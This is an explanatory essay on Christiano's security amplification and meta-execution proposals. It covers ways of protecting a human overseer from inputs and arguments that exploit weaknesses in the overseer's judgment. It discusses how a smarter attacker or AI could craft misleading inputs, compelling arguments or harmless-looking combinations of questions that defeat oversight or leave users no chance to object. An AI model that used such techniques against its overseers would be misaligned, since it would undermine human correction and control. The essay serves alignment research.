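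These changes of mind are not errors in themselves, since the policy proposals have no agreed right answer and some people may have learned something. More worryingly, false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones, and people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate (the correlation was 0.05). Listeners who respond to true and false claims alike could presumably be led to a false conclusion. Nobody argued the other side in these conversations, but experiments with human judges in debates test how much an opponent helps.

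### How close this comes to a decisive attack

None of these experiments produced the decisive attack that theorists fear, because no input made nearly everyone misjudge a question with a checkable answer when they had time to check it. The altered animal pictures changed almost everyone's answer, but there was no independent fact for people to get wrong. The trained answers about the passages misled most readers about a fact, but those readers were rushed and had no help.

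The AI systems in the 2026 study were far more capable than the ones Wen and colleagues had trained, yet they failed to convince about half of their opponents. This is evidence against the most pessimistic view of human judgment, on which almost any strong search would find a failure. If short, decisive arguments were common, one might expect a persuasive AI system to find more of them in 14 minutes.

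The evidence is weaker about rare attacks. An input that works on everyone but turns up once in a million tries would probably not appear in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems in those conversations were also following a general strategy for informing people, and had not trained on millions of human reactions to find whatever works. A system in training could run a search of that size against a model of H. The experiments on pictures and games suggest that the attacks it found would also work on H to the extent that the model was accurate.

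The averages also don't show whether the same people are fooled every time, which matters a great deal for amplification. Suppose a misleading contract summary fools 30% of readers. Each reader might have a 30% chance of being fooled on any given day, in which case several readings by H would usually correct the mistake. Or the same 30% of readers might be fooled every time. If H is one of them, every copy of H will be fooled too, so an input that misleads only a minority of people can still mislead a system built from one person.

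To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to show the same person the same input repeatedly, without the person remembering it. Wen and colleagues didn't let any evaluator see a question twice, because people might do better the second time. A fair estimate of how safe simple questions are for an overseer would require testing one person repeatedly, because a group's error rate could be low on every question even if each member had a few questions they always got wrong.

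## Security amplification and meta-execution

Suppose H gets 1% of questions wrong. If the errors are random slips that could happen on any question, a majority vote among three independent copies of H will correct most of them. The majority is wrong only when at least two copies slip on the same question, which happens about 0.03% of the time. But if H always gets the same 1% of questions wrong, all three copies will get them wrong too, and the error rate stays at 1%. An attacker who knows these questions will ask only them, and the error rate becomes 100%.

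Engineers use the same arithmetic to make machines more reliable than their parts. Lyons analysed a computer with three identical modules and a circuit that passes on the majority output. The computer keeps working if any one module fails, as long as the voting circuit works. But if all three modules share a design flaw, they will fail together.

Christiano distinguishes the problem of reliability amplification from that of security amplification. The first is to combine copies of an agent to lower its chance of failure on a given input, and the second is to combine copies so that the inputs on which they consistently fail become harder to find.

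### Why voting is needed but not enough

Amplification needs protection against random errors because delegation multiplies them. Suppose an answer depends on ten subanswers, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, and one mistake is enough to spoil it. The answer is then wrong about 10% of the time. If each subanswer depends on ten more, the error rate rises to about 63%. Having three copies vote on every subanswer cuts the error rate for ten subanswers from 10% to about 0.3%, but takes three times as much computation.

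Simple voting assumes that the right answers match, but two good transit plans may have little in common. In Christiano's version, three agents discuss a decision, propose one action each, and then vote for every proposal they approve of. The system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. This works only if agents with good proposals can recognise each other's proposals as good. If 99 out of 100 possible answers are good but the agents proposing them can't agree on one, the failure rate stays at 1%. The discussion also takes time that the agents could have spent on the decision, and a malicious agent much cleverer than the other two could steer the discussion.

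*A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (2024) has several checkers vote on a language model's output. If enough of them disapprove, the model generates a new output, and this repeats until one passes. The paper proves that, under a certain condition, the failure rate can be made as low as desired and falls exponentially as spending rises. However, an unsafe output that this kind of checker reliably approves would pass no matter how many checkers voted.

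### What security amplification has to achieve

The security problem, which Christiano posed in 2016, is to use a policy A to build another policy, A⁺, for which bad inputs are significantly harder to find. A policy is a rule that determines how an agent responds to any input, and a bad input is one on which the policy fails to do even roughly what people want. If A takes a second to respond, A⁺ might take a day, so it can consult A many thousands of times.

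He measures security by how hard it is to find a bad input rather than by how common bad inputs are. Even if only one contract summary in a million misleads H, H is still insecure if a tram manufacturer can easily write such a summary. *Universality and security amplification* later tried to make this difficulty precise with a measure called query complexity, which depends on how likely a harmless random process is to produce the input.

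Each round of security amplification should multiply the difficulty instead of adding a fixed amount to it. Suppose an attacker needs one week to find an attack on H. If each round adds a week, an attack on the system after 20 rounds takes 21 weeks. If each round doubles the time, it takes about a million weeks, or 20,000 years. (Difficulty has no single scale in practice, since one attacker may have more computing power and another may know H better. Christiano asks only that some reasonable measure of it should rise.)

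Each round would end with distillation, and the next would start from the distilled model. Without distillation, the number of consultations would grow too fast. If each A⁺ consulted its predecessor a thousand times, three rounds would take a billion consultations of H per answer. The models need not become more capable, because the aim is only to remove H's weaknesses gradually.

The method also needs a reasonably secure starting point. If random documents often made H behave badly, the method probably couldn't make groups of H secure. Christiano thinks people meet this requirement because other people can't reliably exploit a careful overseer. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments cast some doubt on that assumption, since ordinary AI systems changed the minds of almost half their opponents in one conversation. But those were opinions on policy, and the same people might have resisted a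 request to do something plainly harmful.

Security amplification is closely related to capability amplification, which uses many copies of a weak policy to build a more capable one. If "capability" includes coping with hostile inputs, security is part of it. Christiano expects the same mechanism to amplify both security and capability, but he thinks reliability probably needs a different one. He still treats security separately because it might be achievable even if the rest of capability amplification is not, or the reverse.

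If security amplification worked, an overseer could safely judge the results of a much larger search. In the earlier example, where an assistant drafts 100,000 transit proposals, the danger came from the few drafts that H wildly overrates. A judge with fewer such weaknesses could choose among more drafts before encountering one it wildly overrates.

Christiano describes two limits of security amplification. It removes only vulnerabilities that came from the human, and leaves any that the learning process adds. It also can't protect an overseer from the model it is training. To train a model safely, the overseer has to understand what the model is doing well enough to judge it, which Christiano calls informed oversight. Every distillation step depends on informed oversight, so security amplification can't supply it.

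### How meta-execution works

Meta-execution is Christiano's proposal for building A⁺. In the transit example, H reads the whole question at the top of the tree and decides how to split it, whereas in meta-execution even the top worker doesn't read the whole input. Workers receive messages made up of text and pointers to other messages or workers. In the first message, the top worker is asked what an agent in state [red] should do after receiving input [blue], where the colours stand for pointers. The top worker knows that there is an input, but not what it contains.

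A worker who receives a message can do four things:

- follow a pointer and look at the message behind it
- create a new worker and get a pointer to it
- send a worker a message, which may include pointers, and see the reply
- finish by replying to whoever asked the question

The system starts with a budget of, say, a billion operations. Viewing or sending a message uses one operation, and a worker who delegates a task passes on part of the remaining budget. A worker with no budget left must reply immediately, even if only to report that it has run out.

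Messages and workers never change. If worker A answers a question, the system keeps the original A, who has no memory of the question, and adds a second worker, A′, who remembers it. Christiano chose this design so that workers wouldn't need shared rules about when they may alter each other's data. It should also help with security, because a worker who has read something harmful doesn't replace the one who hasn't.

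Finally, the system has to turn the workers' reply into an action. It can ask for the first character of the output, then for the rest of the string, and so on, until only yes-or-no questions remain. If a worker answers one of these with anything other than yes or no, the system can ask again.

Donovan, a reader of Christiano's account, asked what each part of this design is for. A simpler version could start with the specific question someone wants answered, rather than with the question of what an agent should do with an unseen input. Donovan suggested that the tree of workers mainly adds capability, while the extra layer of indirection mainly adds security. This is roughly right, although pointers also add capability because they let workers handle objects too large for anyone to read.

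### What each worker sees

Dai asked Christiano for a complete example and supplied a subtly ambiguous sentence. It begins "Some of the undisciplined children in his class" and goes on to say that they "couldn't sit still" for longer than a few seconds. The task was to work out what it means. Christiano described the upper part of the tree, and the table shows what some of its workers would see. (He didn't go down to single words, so the row about "still" is invented.)

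| The worker's question | What the worker can see | What the worker does |
|---|---|---|
| What does the sentence with the list of words {X} mean? | The question and a pointer | Tries each way of cutting the list in two and asks about both parts |
| What are the most plausible meanings of the phrase with the list of words {a}? | The question and a pointer | Cuts the phrase again, or asks about a single word |
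| What can "still" mean? | One word | Lists "motionless", "even now" and "nevertheless" |
| What could a phrase with meaning {p} and a phrase with meaning {q} mean together? | The grammatical form of each meaning, with pointers for the details | Builds a combined meaning from the pointers |
| How plausible is it that someone meant {m}? | The question and a pointer | Asks what would follow from {m} and how else a person might have expressed it |

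Dai's full sentence has 20 words, so it can be cut in 19 places, one of which is after "class". For that cut, the workers on the left find a noun phrase that refers to something, {y}, and those on the right find a verb phrase that attributes a property, {w}, to whatever the noun phrase refers to. Another worker combines the two into the claim that {y} has property {w}. This worker can get the grammar right without learning that the sentence is about children.

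The worker who sees "still" knows the word's possible meanings but not which one applies. It may imagine sentences that contain the word, but it can't check whether any resembles the real one. Other workers later choose the meaning by comparing how plausible the combined meanings are.

Christiano's method finds one reading of the sentence, that certain undisciplined children couldn't sit still. The sentence could also mean, more loosely, that undisciplined children tended to have trouble sitting still. He wasn't sure the workers would find the looser reading without searching a large database for similar uses or deliberately looking for meanings close to the literal one.

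The full tree is also enormous. If workers ask about both parts of every cut and never reuse an answer, a 20-word sentence leads to 3¹⁹ (more than a billion) requests for the meaning of a phrase. In practice, a distilled model would have to answer for whole phrases at once.

Dai also asked how such a system recovers when H misunderstands a word. Another participant suggested running several versions of a query with different random choices, but this can't correct a mistake that every copy makes. Dai's example was a concept that the whole field of linguistics has got wrong. A programmer debugging a translation program can check whether an intermediate result makes sense, but no worker here sees enough to do that.

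The other participant proposed working backwards from a known right answer and asking at each step how the subanswers should have differed. Dai doubted that this would reliably find the fault, since several subanswers could each explain the mistake. Christiano expected to add the failure to a record of past experience instead of repairing the tree, and to rely on workers to consider that record in later decisions. Those workers would then face the difficulty, and they may share the original misunderstanding.

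### A magic phrase

An attacker controls the original input, but most workers see only what other workers have produced from it. Christiano hopes this makes attacks harder, and he applied the idea to three hypothetical weaknesses. He warned that his discussion was informal and that he couldn't show convincingly that meta-execution would address any of them.

The first weakness is a phrase, "not playing solitaire", that makes A fail badly whenever A sees it. Nobody knows about the phrase, so the workers can't watch for it. The defence has to work without finding the weakness, because the real attacker may be much cleverer than the workers. Christiano also considers a harsher version in which A fails just by thinking of the phrase. A worker who read "not playing so" one letter at a time might then guess the ending and fail.

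In meta-execution, the phrase "isn't playing solitaire" arrives as a pointer to a string. Some workers split the string into words, and a different worker sees each word. Others build up the meaning as a claim that something, [x], has the property [y]. [y] points to the absence of another property, and that property points to the performance of some action. The group can then reason about a person who isn't playing solitaire, even though no worker has read the whole phrase.

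But the workers write sentences of their own when they process this meaning, and an attacker might arrange the input so that the natural thing to write is "not playing solitaire". Workers can make this harder by choosing their wording partly at random. The attacker then has to create a situation in which the workers are still very likely to write the phrase themselves.

Random wording turns a failure that happens every time into one that happens occasionally, which voting can correct. If the attacker's best document makes the phrase appear in 1% of runs, a majority vote over three independent runs reduces the failure rate to about 0.03%. But keeping the rate for a single run down to 1% requires each message to be very unlikely to contain the phrase. In a run of a million messages, the chance per message can be no more than about one in 100 million.

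A common phrase such as "one more" would turn up too often for this to work. Christiano accepts that limit, because an agent who fails on everyday phrases isn't secure enough to start with. He also answers the objection that reading a long message word by word would take an absurd amount of work. One round can break a thousand-word message into sentences, and another can break the sentences into words, with smaller tasks allowing more care.

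The method looks most promising when the harm depends on how something appears, as with H's habit of trusting official-looking tables. A worker who receives "the table with rows [x]" doesn't see the crest or the neat columns, and has to ask where the figures came from. Changing the words won't help if the trigger is an idea rather than particular wording. Christiano suggested testing this with people as workers. Experimenters would pick a simple idea and see whether the group could make decisions without anyone encountering it, even when someone had designed the inputs to bring it up.

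### An unreasonably compelling argument

In Christiano's second case, A is good at judging arguments that people make and usually ends up with more accurate beliefs after hearing them. A more powerful intelligence might still find arguments that would convince A of almost anything. Splitting such an argument into words doesn't help because someone eventually has to decide whether it is sound.

Meta-execution would also have to make that decision abstractly. A worker would consider whether conclusion [x] follows from premises [a] and [b], with all three behind pointers. The worker could open the pointers, read everything and rely on intuition, but that would expose the worker to the whole argument. Christiano believes that people can find procedures at least slightly more abstract than that, and that they would trust the results more than their direct impressions. He regards this as a hypothesis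 to test.

Suppose the tram manufacturer argues that the quoted price covers a complete line, that a complete line includes trams, and that the price therefore includes trams. H finds this convincing on a quick reading. In meta-execution, one worker asks whether the two premises use "complete" in the same sense, and other workers look up each use. They find that the contract defines a complete line as track, power and stations. The argument was convincing because the word changed meaning between the premises, and the workers discovered this without having to resist the argument's overall effect.

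An argument is unreasonably compelling, by the test described earlier, if H would no longer endorse being persuaded by it after understanding how it worked. When an abstract review fails to expose such an argument, Christiano sees two possible explanations. One of the steps may be misleading, in which case another round of security amplification can examine that step more carefully. Or the steps may be fine, but the worker may misjudge whether they add up to a good reason. The workers can review that judgment too, but that review could go wrong in the same way.

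### An argument that survives every review

In the limiting case, which Christiano calls a fixed point, an argument convinces H, a summary of why it convinced H looks sound, a summary of that review looks sound too, and so on without end. If such an argument exists for a false conclusion, no number of rounds can make an attack harder to find than that argument. If an attacker could find it in a year, even twenty rounds would give no more than a year's protection.

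Christiano wasn't sure that such an argument would count as an attack. If someone fully understands how an argument works and is still convinced, it seems to convince them for reasons they endorse. He could imagine a plainly wrong argument of this kind in principle, but found it very hard to construct a plausible one.

For a crude example, suppose H has a very bad rule for judging evidence and believes any claim that nobody has refuted. The manufacturer points out that nobody has shown that the trams are excluded, so H concludes that the price includes them. When asked on review whether this was a good reason, H notes that nobody has refuted the rule and approves. Further reviews have the same result because H uses the rule to judge the rule.

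The group in this example could escape if a worker asked whether anyone has shown that the trams are included. Nobody has, so the rule supports the opposite conclusion equally well, and H can see that both can't be true. To block security amplification completely, an argument must remain convincing under every relevant question the workers might ask, not just under repeated reviews of why it was convincing. That makes fixed points harder to construct but doesn't rule them out, because workers could keep accepting a bad rule indefinitely if it never led to a visible contradiction.

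Whether a surviving argument is an attack depends partly on its subject. Whether the contract includes the trams is a question of fact, so an argument that reliably gives H the wrong answer is an attack even if H endorses every step. Christiano's doubt is stronger on questions of value, where what H would endorse after full reflection may be the best standard available. But all the reviews in a fixed point come from the same H, so endorsement at every level shows that H is consistent but is weaker evidence that H is right.

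### A broken intuition

A person may be able to answer a question within twenty seconds but have no idea how, which leaves no visible steps to examine. If most of these intuitions are sound and a few are badly wrong, an attacker can build an argument whose conclusion depends on one of the bad ones. Christiano's example is a thought experiment about simulations and torture that makes a person panic and give an irrational answer.

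The workers can't look inside the intuition, but they can change how they use it. They can put many randomly varied versions of the question to fresh copies, in case the answer depends on one wording. They can examine the question abstractly for signs that intuition is unreliable there, and compare the reaction with reactions to similar cases. They can also treat a strong reaction as evidence without letting it settle the matter, for example when a thought experiment makes H feel that some action is extraordinarily important.

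Suppose H recoils from a plan because its summary mentions a child hurt by a tram. Variants might replace the child with an adult, the tram with a bus, or the injury with an annual accident rate. If H objects only to the original version, the workers have reason to discount the reaction. If H objects to all of them, the workers can't tell from the variants whether H has a sound concern about safety or the intuition itself is mistaken.

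Christiano again asks on what grounds anyone would call the intuition a vulnerability if it passes every test. As with the fixed point, the answer is that some intuitions concern facts that people can check in another way, and those intuitions can be wrong however stable they are. For example, H might consistently underestimate how often rare accidents happen. All the variants would then agree on the wrong figure, and the workers would need accident records to correct it.

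### Whether meta-execution can work at all

Christiano considered this the largest uncertainty in his proposal. Even if meta-execution worked, he thought, it would be hard to tell whether it had made the system more secure. His evidence came from a summer of experiments with meta-execution in a programming project called dwimmer. The experiments made him significantly more optimistic about judging things abstractly, but left him unsure whether it was a practical way to automate programming. Experimenters can try the method with people as workers, without waiting for advanced AI.

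Eliezer Yudkowsky questioned whether short-lived workers could be capable enough. In an exchange published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he described a system that uses copies of a smart agent that has not yet learned much mathematics. Each copy works for at most one day. One person can come to understand a difficult subject over months, but it isn't obvious that a series of strangers could do so by leaving each other notes. Meta-execution makes the problem harder because each worker reads only a small part of the notes.

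A reader of Christiano's proposal had a different concern, that it sounded like a bureaucracy of well-behaved agents, which might not behave well as a whole. The three test cases do not address this, because they all assume that the group will be safe if no single worker meets a harmful input.

Christiano later added a note to his 2016 proposal saying that he still found the general approach plausible, but that meta-execution "on its own can't work". The note gives no reason, and his later writing doesn't identify one explicitly, but *Universality and security amplification* describes two problems that could explain it. First, some human skills, such as translation, may be impossible to divide among workers who see only fragments. Second, a group of workers can be uncooperative even when each worker cooperates. For example, they might ask what the user wants and then ask which behaviour best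 achieves it. Both questions look innocent, but the resulting plan may give the user no chance to object.

The note's wording fits the problem of lost skills slightly better. Christiano later proposed continuing to divide tasks while the system learns from outside sources what its workers can no longer supply, so meta-execution would not be used alone. But the other problem also requires something beyond meta-execution, since the workers would need to understand which combinations of harmless-looking questions are dangerous.

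## The recursive argument, premise by premise

Christiano's three test cases suggest how meta-execution might weaken particular attacks. He also gave a general argument, meant to cover attacks nobody has thought of. A large group can answer a complicated question by splitting it into simpler ones, so perhaps no member has to read a message complicated enough to harm them.

He uses "query" for anything a person can ask interactively over a text channel, including follow-up messages. Suppose the complexity of a query can be measured. Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person, and let k⁰ be the level at which queries become too simple to split. If kᴬ is higher than k⁰, all the unsplittable queries are safe. Every query above k⁰ splits into simpler ones, so a query just complex enough to harm one person reaches the group's members as pieces too simple to harm them. The simplest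 attack on the group is therefore more complex than the simplest attack on a member.

Suppose the simplest attack on H has complexity 30, and every split lowers the complexity by at least 2. A query of complexity 31 becomes pieces of complexity 29 or less, which H can handle. To put a harmful piece in front of any member, an attacker needs a query of complexity at least 32. In the next round, each member is itself a group of this kind, so the attacker needs at least 34. Christiano hopes that after enough rounds, no attack of feasible complexity will remain.

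He lists five things the argument needs:

- a procedure for splitting queries
- a suitable measure of complexity
- a reason to think that every query above k⁰ splits into strictly simpler pieces
- a reason to think that every query below k⁰ is safe
- a reason to think that the group behaves well as long as each member does

His candidate for the splitting procedure is meta-execution, which uses pointers so that no worker has to read the whole query. But workers also read replies, and those replies are part of the query they face. Ten harmless questions about a contract could return ten phrases that together make up the misleading summary. So the messages passed up the tree have to be simple, as well as those passed down.

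### Measuring complexity

Christiano measures a query's complexity by how unlikely a harmless random process would be to produce it. He imagines choosing at random among all the strategies he might use to pick a random query without trying to cause harm. He might type random characters, ask about an event in his life, or arrange all possible questions in a hierarchy and flip a coin at each branch. He supposes that half the time he uses a strategy that matters for the mathematics, which is to generate a random query, consider how a group would answer it, and pick one of the queries that come up along the way.

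If µ(Q) is the probability that this process produces the query Q, then the complexity of Q is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

Using base-2 logarithms, we measure complexity in bits. A query that turns up once in 1,024 random tries has a complexity of 10 bits, and one that turns up once in a million has about 20. Each extra bit doubles the number of tries an attacker would expect to need.

Complexity in this sense depends little on length. A standard tender form may be simple even if it runs to several pages, and a peculiar six-word sentence is complex. The process must also be harmless for the measure to be useful. If just 1% of its strategies were malicious and produced the most damaging message available, that message would have a complexity of less than 7 bits, so the worst attack would count as one of the simplest queries.

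Measuring one query at a time can also make an attack look harder to find than it is. Suppose a misleading contract summary fools H whatever 15-digit reference number appears at the top. Each complete version might have a complexity of 70 bits, which sounds reassuring. But there are 10¹⁵ versions, and the random process would produce one or another of them about once in a million tries, so the attack really has a complexity of about 20 bits. Christiano handles such cases by giving a complexity to a whole distribution of queries, η. It is the largest value of log(η(Q)/µ(Q)) for any query Q, which is roughly the logarithm of the number of harmless samples needed to get one sample from η. (He suggests that it may be better still to use the simplest distribution that is close to η, so that a few freakish members don't dominate the result.)

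He wrote that "there's no way that this is the right definition to use" and invited others to take up the analysis. He thought a better version would need a way of splitting questions in which the links between subquestions and questions form a small-set expander, a network where any small set of points connects to many points outside the set. Even a small collection of subquestions could then have come from many different questions.

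A more practical problem is that k measures the effort of a blind search, and real attackers don't search blindly. An attack of 60 bits would take about 10¹⁸ random tries to find, but a copywriter who knows that H trusts official-looking tables might write one in an afternoon. Gaziv and colleagues' altered pictures also showed how much the search method matters. Splitting could therefore make the simplest attack more complex without much hindering an attacker who understands H well.

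### When a piece is simpler than the whole

Suppose Q asks whether the quoted price of a tram line includes the trams, and one of its pieces, Q′, asks whether page [a] mentions any vehicles. Many other queries could also lead to Q′, including questions about bus contracts, parking and accident reports. Christiano's example is "when did [a] happen?", which could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or the consequences of the Spanish flu.

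Call all the queries that could lead to Q′ its parents, Q₁, Q₂ and so on, and suppose each splits into N pieces. Half the time, the random process picks a query and then one of its pieces. It picks the parent Qᵢ with probability µ(Qᵢ), and then picks Q′ from among the N pieces with probability 1/N. Adding up all the parents gives

µ(Q′) ≥ Σµ(Qᵢ) / 2N.

Q′ is simpler than Q if the process is more likely to produce Q′ than Q, which is guaranteed when Q accounts for less than 1/(2N) of the parents' total probability. With 16 pieces, the threshold is 1/32, or 5 bits. One bit comes from the process taking this route only half the time, and the other four come from the choice among 16 pieces.

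In other words, a piece has to leave out enough about the original query that nobody could guess the original from it. If b is the number of bits it leaves out, then

k(Q′) ≤ k(Q) + log 2N − b.

| Q's share of the parents' probability | Bits left out | Complexity of the piece, for N = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the piece gives the query away) | 0 | Up to 5 bits higher than Q |
| 1/32 | 5 | No higher than Q |
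| 1/64 | 6 | At least 1 bit lower |
| 1/1,024 | 10 | At least 5 bits lower |

The threshold rises with the number of pieces. The workers who parsed Dai's 20-word sentence cut it in 19 places, which gives 38 phrases, and each phrase would have to leave out more than 6.2 bits. A one-word phrase would easily do so. But the 19-word phrases leave out only the first or last word, and the last word of a stock expression is often easy to guess. A phrase that leaves out such a word could be as complex as the whole sentence, or slightly more so.

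Christiano gives two reasons to think the situation is better than the inequality suggests. The random process has other strategies besides splitting, so it may produce a really simple piece directly, whatever its parents are. The workers can also choose their queries partly at random, and the more varied their choices, the larger the set of parents a piece could have come from.

However, the attacker chooses Q. The inequality holds no matter who wrote the query, but the number of bits a piece leaves out depends on the query's content. A manufacturer could fill a contract summary with invented names, so that any phrase containing one of them identifies a single document. A pointer can hide a name from most workers, but some worker eventually has to read the name. The argument requires every piece of every query to leave out enough bits, even when an attacker designed the query to prevent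 this.

As the first row of the table shows, a piece that reveals its parent may be up to 5 bits more complex than the parent, so the parent may be up to 32 times easier to find by random search than the piece. The group could then be easier to attack than H alone, because a query that would not harm H directly could lead a worker to write one that does. If this happened at six successive levels of splitting, the attacker could save up to 30 bits. Splitting a task among more people creates more chances for someone to read a harmful message, so it improves security only if the pieces leave out enough to make up for that.

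### How much harder an attack becomes

Security amplification is supposed to multiply the difficulty of finding an attack in each round, but the argument only guarantees that the pieces are strictly simpler. That is enough if the drop in complexity has a minimum size. Complexity is logarithmic, so adding a fixed number of bits multiplies the number of random tries by a fixed factor. In the earlier example, the complexity of the simplest attack rose from 30 to 32 and then to 34, so each round made an attack four times harder to find.

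Without a minimum size, the gains could shrink with each round. If the first round added one bit, the second half a bit and the third a quarter, and so on, the total would never reach two bits, and no number of rounds would make an attack even four times harder to find. Gains that stay constant but small are nearly as bad. If Q always accounted for 1/33 of its parents' probability, just under the threshold of 1/32, each round would make an attack about 3% harder to find, and 20 rounds would not quite double the difficulty. If the share were 1/64, 20 rounds would make an attack about a million times harder to find. Security depends on the smallest drop in any split, since an attacker can look for queries that split badly.

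Strict simplification guarantees that the splitting ends, because only finitely many queries are simpler than any given one. At most 2ᵏ queries can have a complexity of k bits or less, since each has a probability of at least 2⁻ᵏ and the probabilities can't add up to more than 1. But a 40-bit query could in principle go through a trillion splits before the splitting ends, while meta-execution's budget in Christiano's example is a billion operations.

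Eliminating attacks altogether would also take a very long time. One of the harmless strategies is to type random characters, so no 1,000-character message from a 64-character alphabet can have a complexity much above 6,000 bits. At one bit per round, security amplification would need thousands of rounds to rule out every harmful message of that length. Christiano hopes only to rule out feasible attacks, and a hundred rounds might be plenty for that. Whether they are enough depends on what a clever attacker can feasibly find, which k doesn't determine.

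### Whether simple queries are safe

The recursion needs a safe base case. Christiano asks how many random queries it would take to find an attack on an unaided person. The answer varies between people, so he imagines a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher who knows about every danger anyone has thought of.

People could test this. A person who writes a query every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week produces about 200,000 in a year, and ten people produce about 2 million. Christiano suspects that testers who tried to find attacks would succeed 10 to 1,000 times as often as testers writing random queries. He concludes that it would be easy to check whether 100 million random queries contain an attack. He would be surprised if the search found one that worked on a careful overseer, and if it did, he thinks the overseer could probably learn to resist it. He feels "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ queries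 to contain no attack and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰, but he isn't sure where in that range attacks would begin to appear.

Those numbers are about 27 and 100 bits. The range spans 22 orders of magnitude, so the estimate mostly shows how little anyone knows about where kᴬ lies.

Suppose, generously, that testers tried 10⁸ random queries on an overseer and none succeeded as an attack. The chance that they missed a given attack depends on how often the random process produces it.

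| How often the attack turns up | Complexity | Chance that 10⁸ random queries all miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Once in a million | 20 bits | Practically zero |
| Once in 33 million | 25 bits | 5% |
| Once in 100 million | 27 bits | 37% |
| Once in a billion | 30 bits | 90% |
| Once in 10³⁰ | 100 bits | Practically certain |

A clean result would therefore give 95% confidence that fewer than one random query in 33 million is an attack, but it wouldn't quite show that every simple query is safe. The testers would almost certainly have tried every query of up to about 22 bits. They would have missed about 5% of the 25-bit queries, of which there could be as many as 33 million. A harmful query among those missed would be unlikely to come up at random, but an attacker who knew about it could send it every time.

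Another difficulty is that the group may process a billion messages in a single run of meta-execution. If one message in 100 million were an attack, and the messages resembled the random queries in the test, an average run would include about ten attacks. An overseer with that weakness would still have a 37% chance of passing the test. Voting between separate runs can't help when nearly every run contains an attack. Messages in a real run would probably be simpler and more repetitive than the test's queries, which would help, but passing the test as described wouldn't by itself be enough to certify even one run.

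Ten people working for a year would also fall far short of 10⁸ trials. At 30 seconds per query, that many trials would take 500 person-years, so the team would complete only 2 million. Christiano's figure therefore depends on the testers being about 50 times better than chance at finding attacks. This is within the range he suggested, but nobody has measured it. The testers may well be 50 times better at finding tricks they already know and no better than chance at finding others.

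### Red teams against a smarter attacker

Dai had challenged the use of red teams in 2016, before Christiano wrote the recursive argument. A red team is a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses before a real attacker does. Dai hoped that keeping AI under control would not require it to withstand hostile inputs at all. Christiano replied that it depends on the adversary. A powerful enough attacker can always break into the building, so he would settle for security against attackers no smarter than the best AI that anyone could build with the available computing power. He said ordinary security flaws are so bad because an attacker doesn't need to be much smarter than the defender to exploit them.

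Dai didn't see how this limit made the problem easier. He knew of two ways to secure a computer system. One is to prove that it is secure, but that would need a formal definition of "no smarter than the best AI", which nobody has. The other is to find and fix the weaknesses before an attacker finds them, which a defender can't expect to do if the attacker is even slightly smarter. Christiano thought the only serious candidate was adversarial training, in which red teams search for inputs that make a system fail and the system then trains on them. Dai answered that the kinds of weakness a red team finds depend on its abilities, so an AI system with different abilities might find other kinds.

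He also pointed out that a red team needs a person to tell it what counts as a disaster. That person will fail to recognise some disasters, so the red team won't learn to look for them, and a sufficiently capable attacker will eventually cause one.

Christiano said he had a plausible approach but nothing close to a solution. He hoped that repeated rounds of security amplification would make the set of bad inputs exponentially small. He wanted the system to keep behaving well, with high probability, on any distribution of inputs that is easy enough to sample from. He admitted that the approach did not use his assumption about the attacker's intelligence.

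The recursive argument makes this a better answer to Dai than it first appears, because it gives the red team a much smaller job. The team can check that people respond sensibly to simple queries, instead of trying to find everything that a smarter attacker could find in a complete AI system. If no simple query is an attack, a smarter attacker can't find one either. But such an attacker could still look for complicated queries that fail to split into simple ones, so red teams would have to test the splitting procedure as well.

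Dai's point about the human judge still applies. Testers will count a query as safe if the overseer's response looks fine to them. If they share the overseer's weakness, a successful attack will also look fine. In the transit example, a tester who trusts official-looking tables would see nothing wrong when H trusted one. Testers can avoid this problem on questions with a known answer, such as whether a contract includes the trams, but not on disputed moral questions.

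### Whether good members make a good group

Christiano's argument is about removing human weaknesses, so he treated this condition as a side issue, though he considered it an important open question. He thought security and reliability amplification could probably stop harmful ideas from spreading between workers, because both apply to groups as well as individuals. However, researchers lacked the tools to analyse this.

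Christiano was more concerned about groups that carry out a dangerous plan by accident. For example, workers might ask what the user wants and then which behaviour best achieves it. He could imagine an existing person avoiding this if they were paranoid enough, but his optimism depended on researchers learning more about which kinds of optimisation cause trouble.

In later discussion, Christiano suggested that the second question should ask a worker what to do given that {V} is the best guess about the user's values, rather than which behaviour is best according to {V}. This wording leaves room to consult the user, and it helps a worker see that something has gone wrong if the plan includes stopping the user from interfering. But Christiano didn't know whether workers could stay this cautious throughout a computation. Readers of his original example had assumed that workers would allow for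 uncertainty about {V} anyway, which shows how easily two people can read the same instruction differently.

An attacker may also be able to combine the actions of harmless workers into something harmful. One critic of Christiano's approach argued that meta-execution is Turing-complete, meaning that suitable workers could carry out any computation. An attacker might then write an input that leads the group to run the attacker's program without harming any individual worker. Similarly, in a software attack called return-oriented programming, an attacker who can't add code to a system runs harmless fragments of its existing code in a harmful order. The critic added, crediting William Saunders, that workers who see very little may find it harder to notice such an input, so the whole system might lose the security that each worker gains.

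Yudkowsky made the most general form of this objection in the exchange that MIRI published. He compared the group to the Chinese Room, philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a man who speaks only English follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols, and the room as a whole produces sensible Chinese replies. Searle argued that the room does not understand Chinese. Yudkowsky argued instead that the whole can understand something the man inside doesn't, so the man has no say in what the room orders from a Chinese restaurant. Christiano had described people who live for one day and pass around each other's phone numbers, with nobody aware of the larger picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" and saw no reason to think that its members' good intentions would carry over to the whole.

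His test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a mathematical method for training neural networks. He chose it because he knew of no everyday comparison that would explain it well enough for someone to use it in a design. Suppose each worker starts the day knowing arithmetic and understands algebra by the evening. If the group invents the method anyway, it must be following some procedure that its members don't understand. Even if the members were decent people with full permission to object, they couldn't tell whether the group was using the method for good or ill.

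Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole, and said his argument was never that "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned". He thinks systems become harmful because of particular optimisation pressures, so he wants to start with weak agents that contain no harmful optimisation, combine them in ways that add none, and repeat. This is a reasonable answer, but it requires both that each agent behaves well and that every way of combining them is harmless, and nobody has a test for the second condition.

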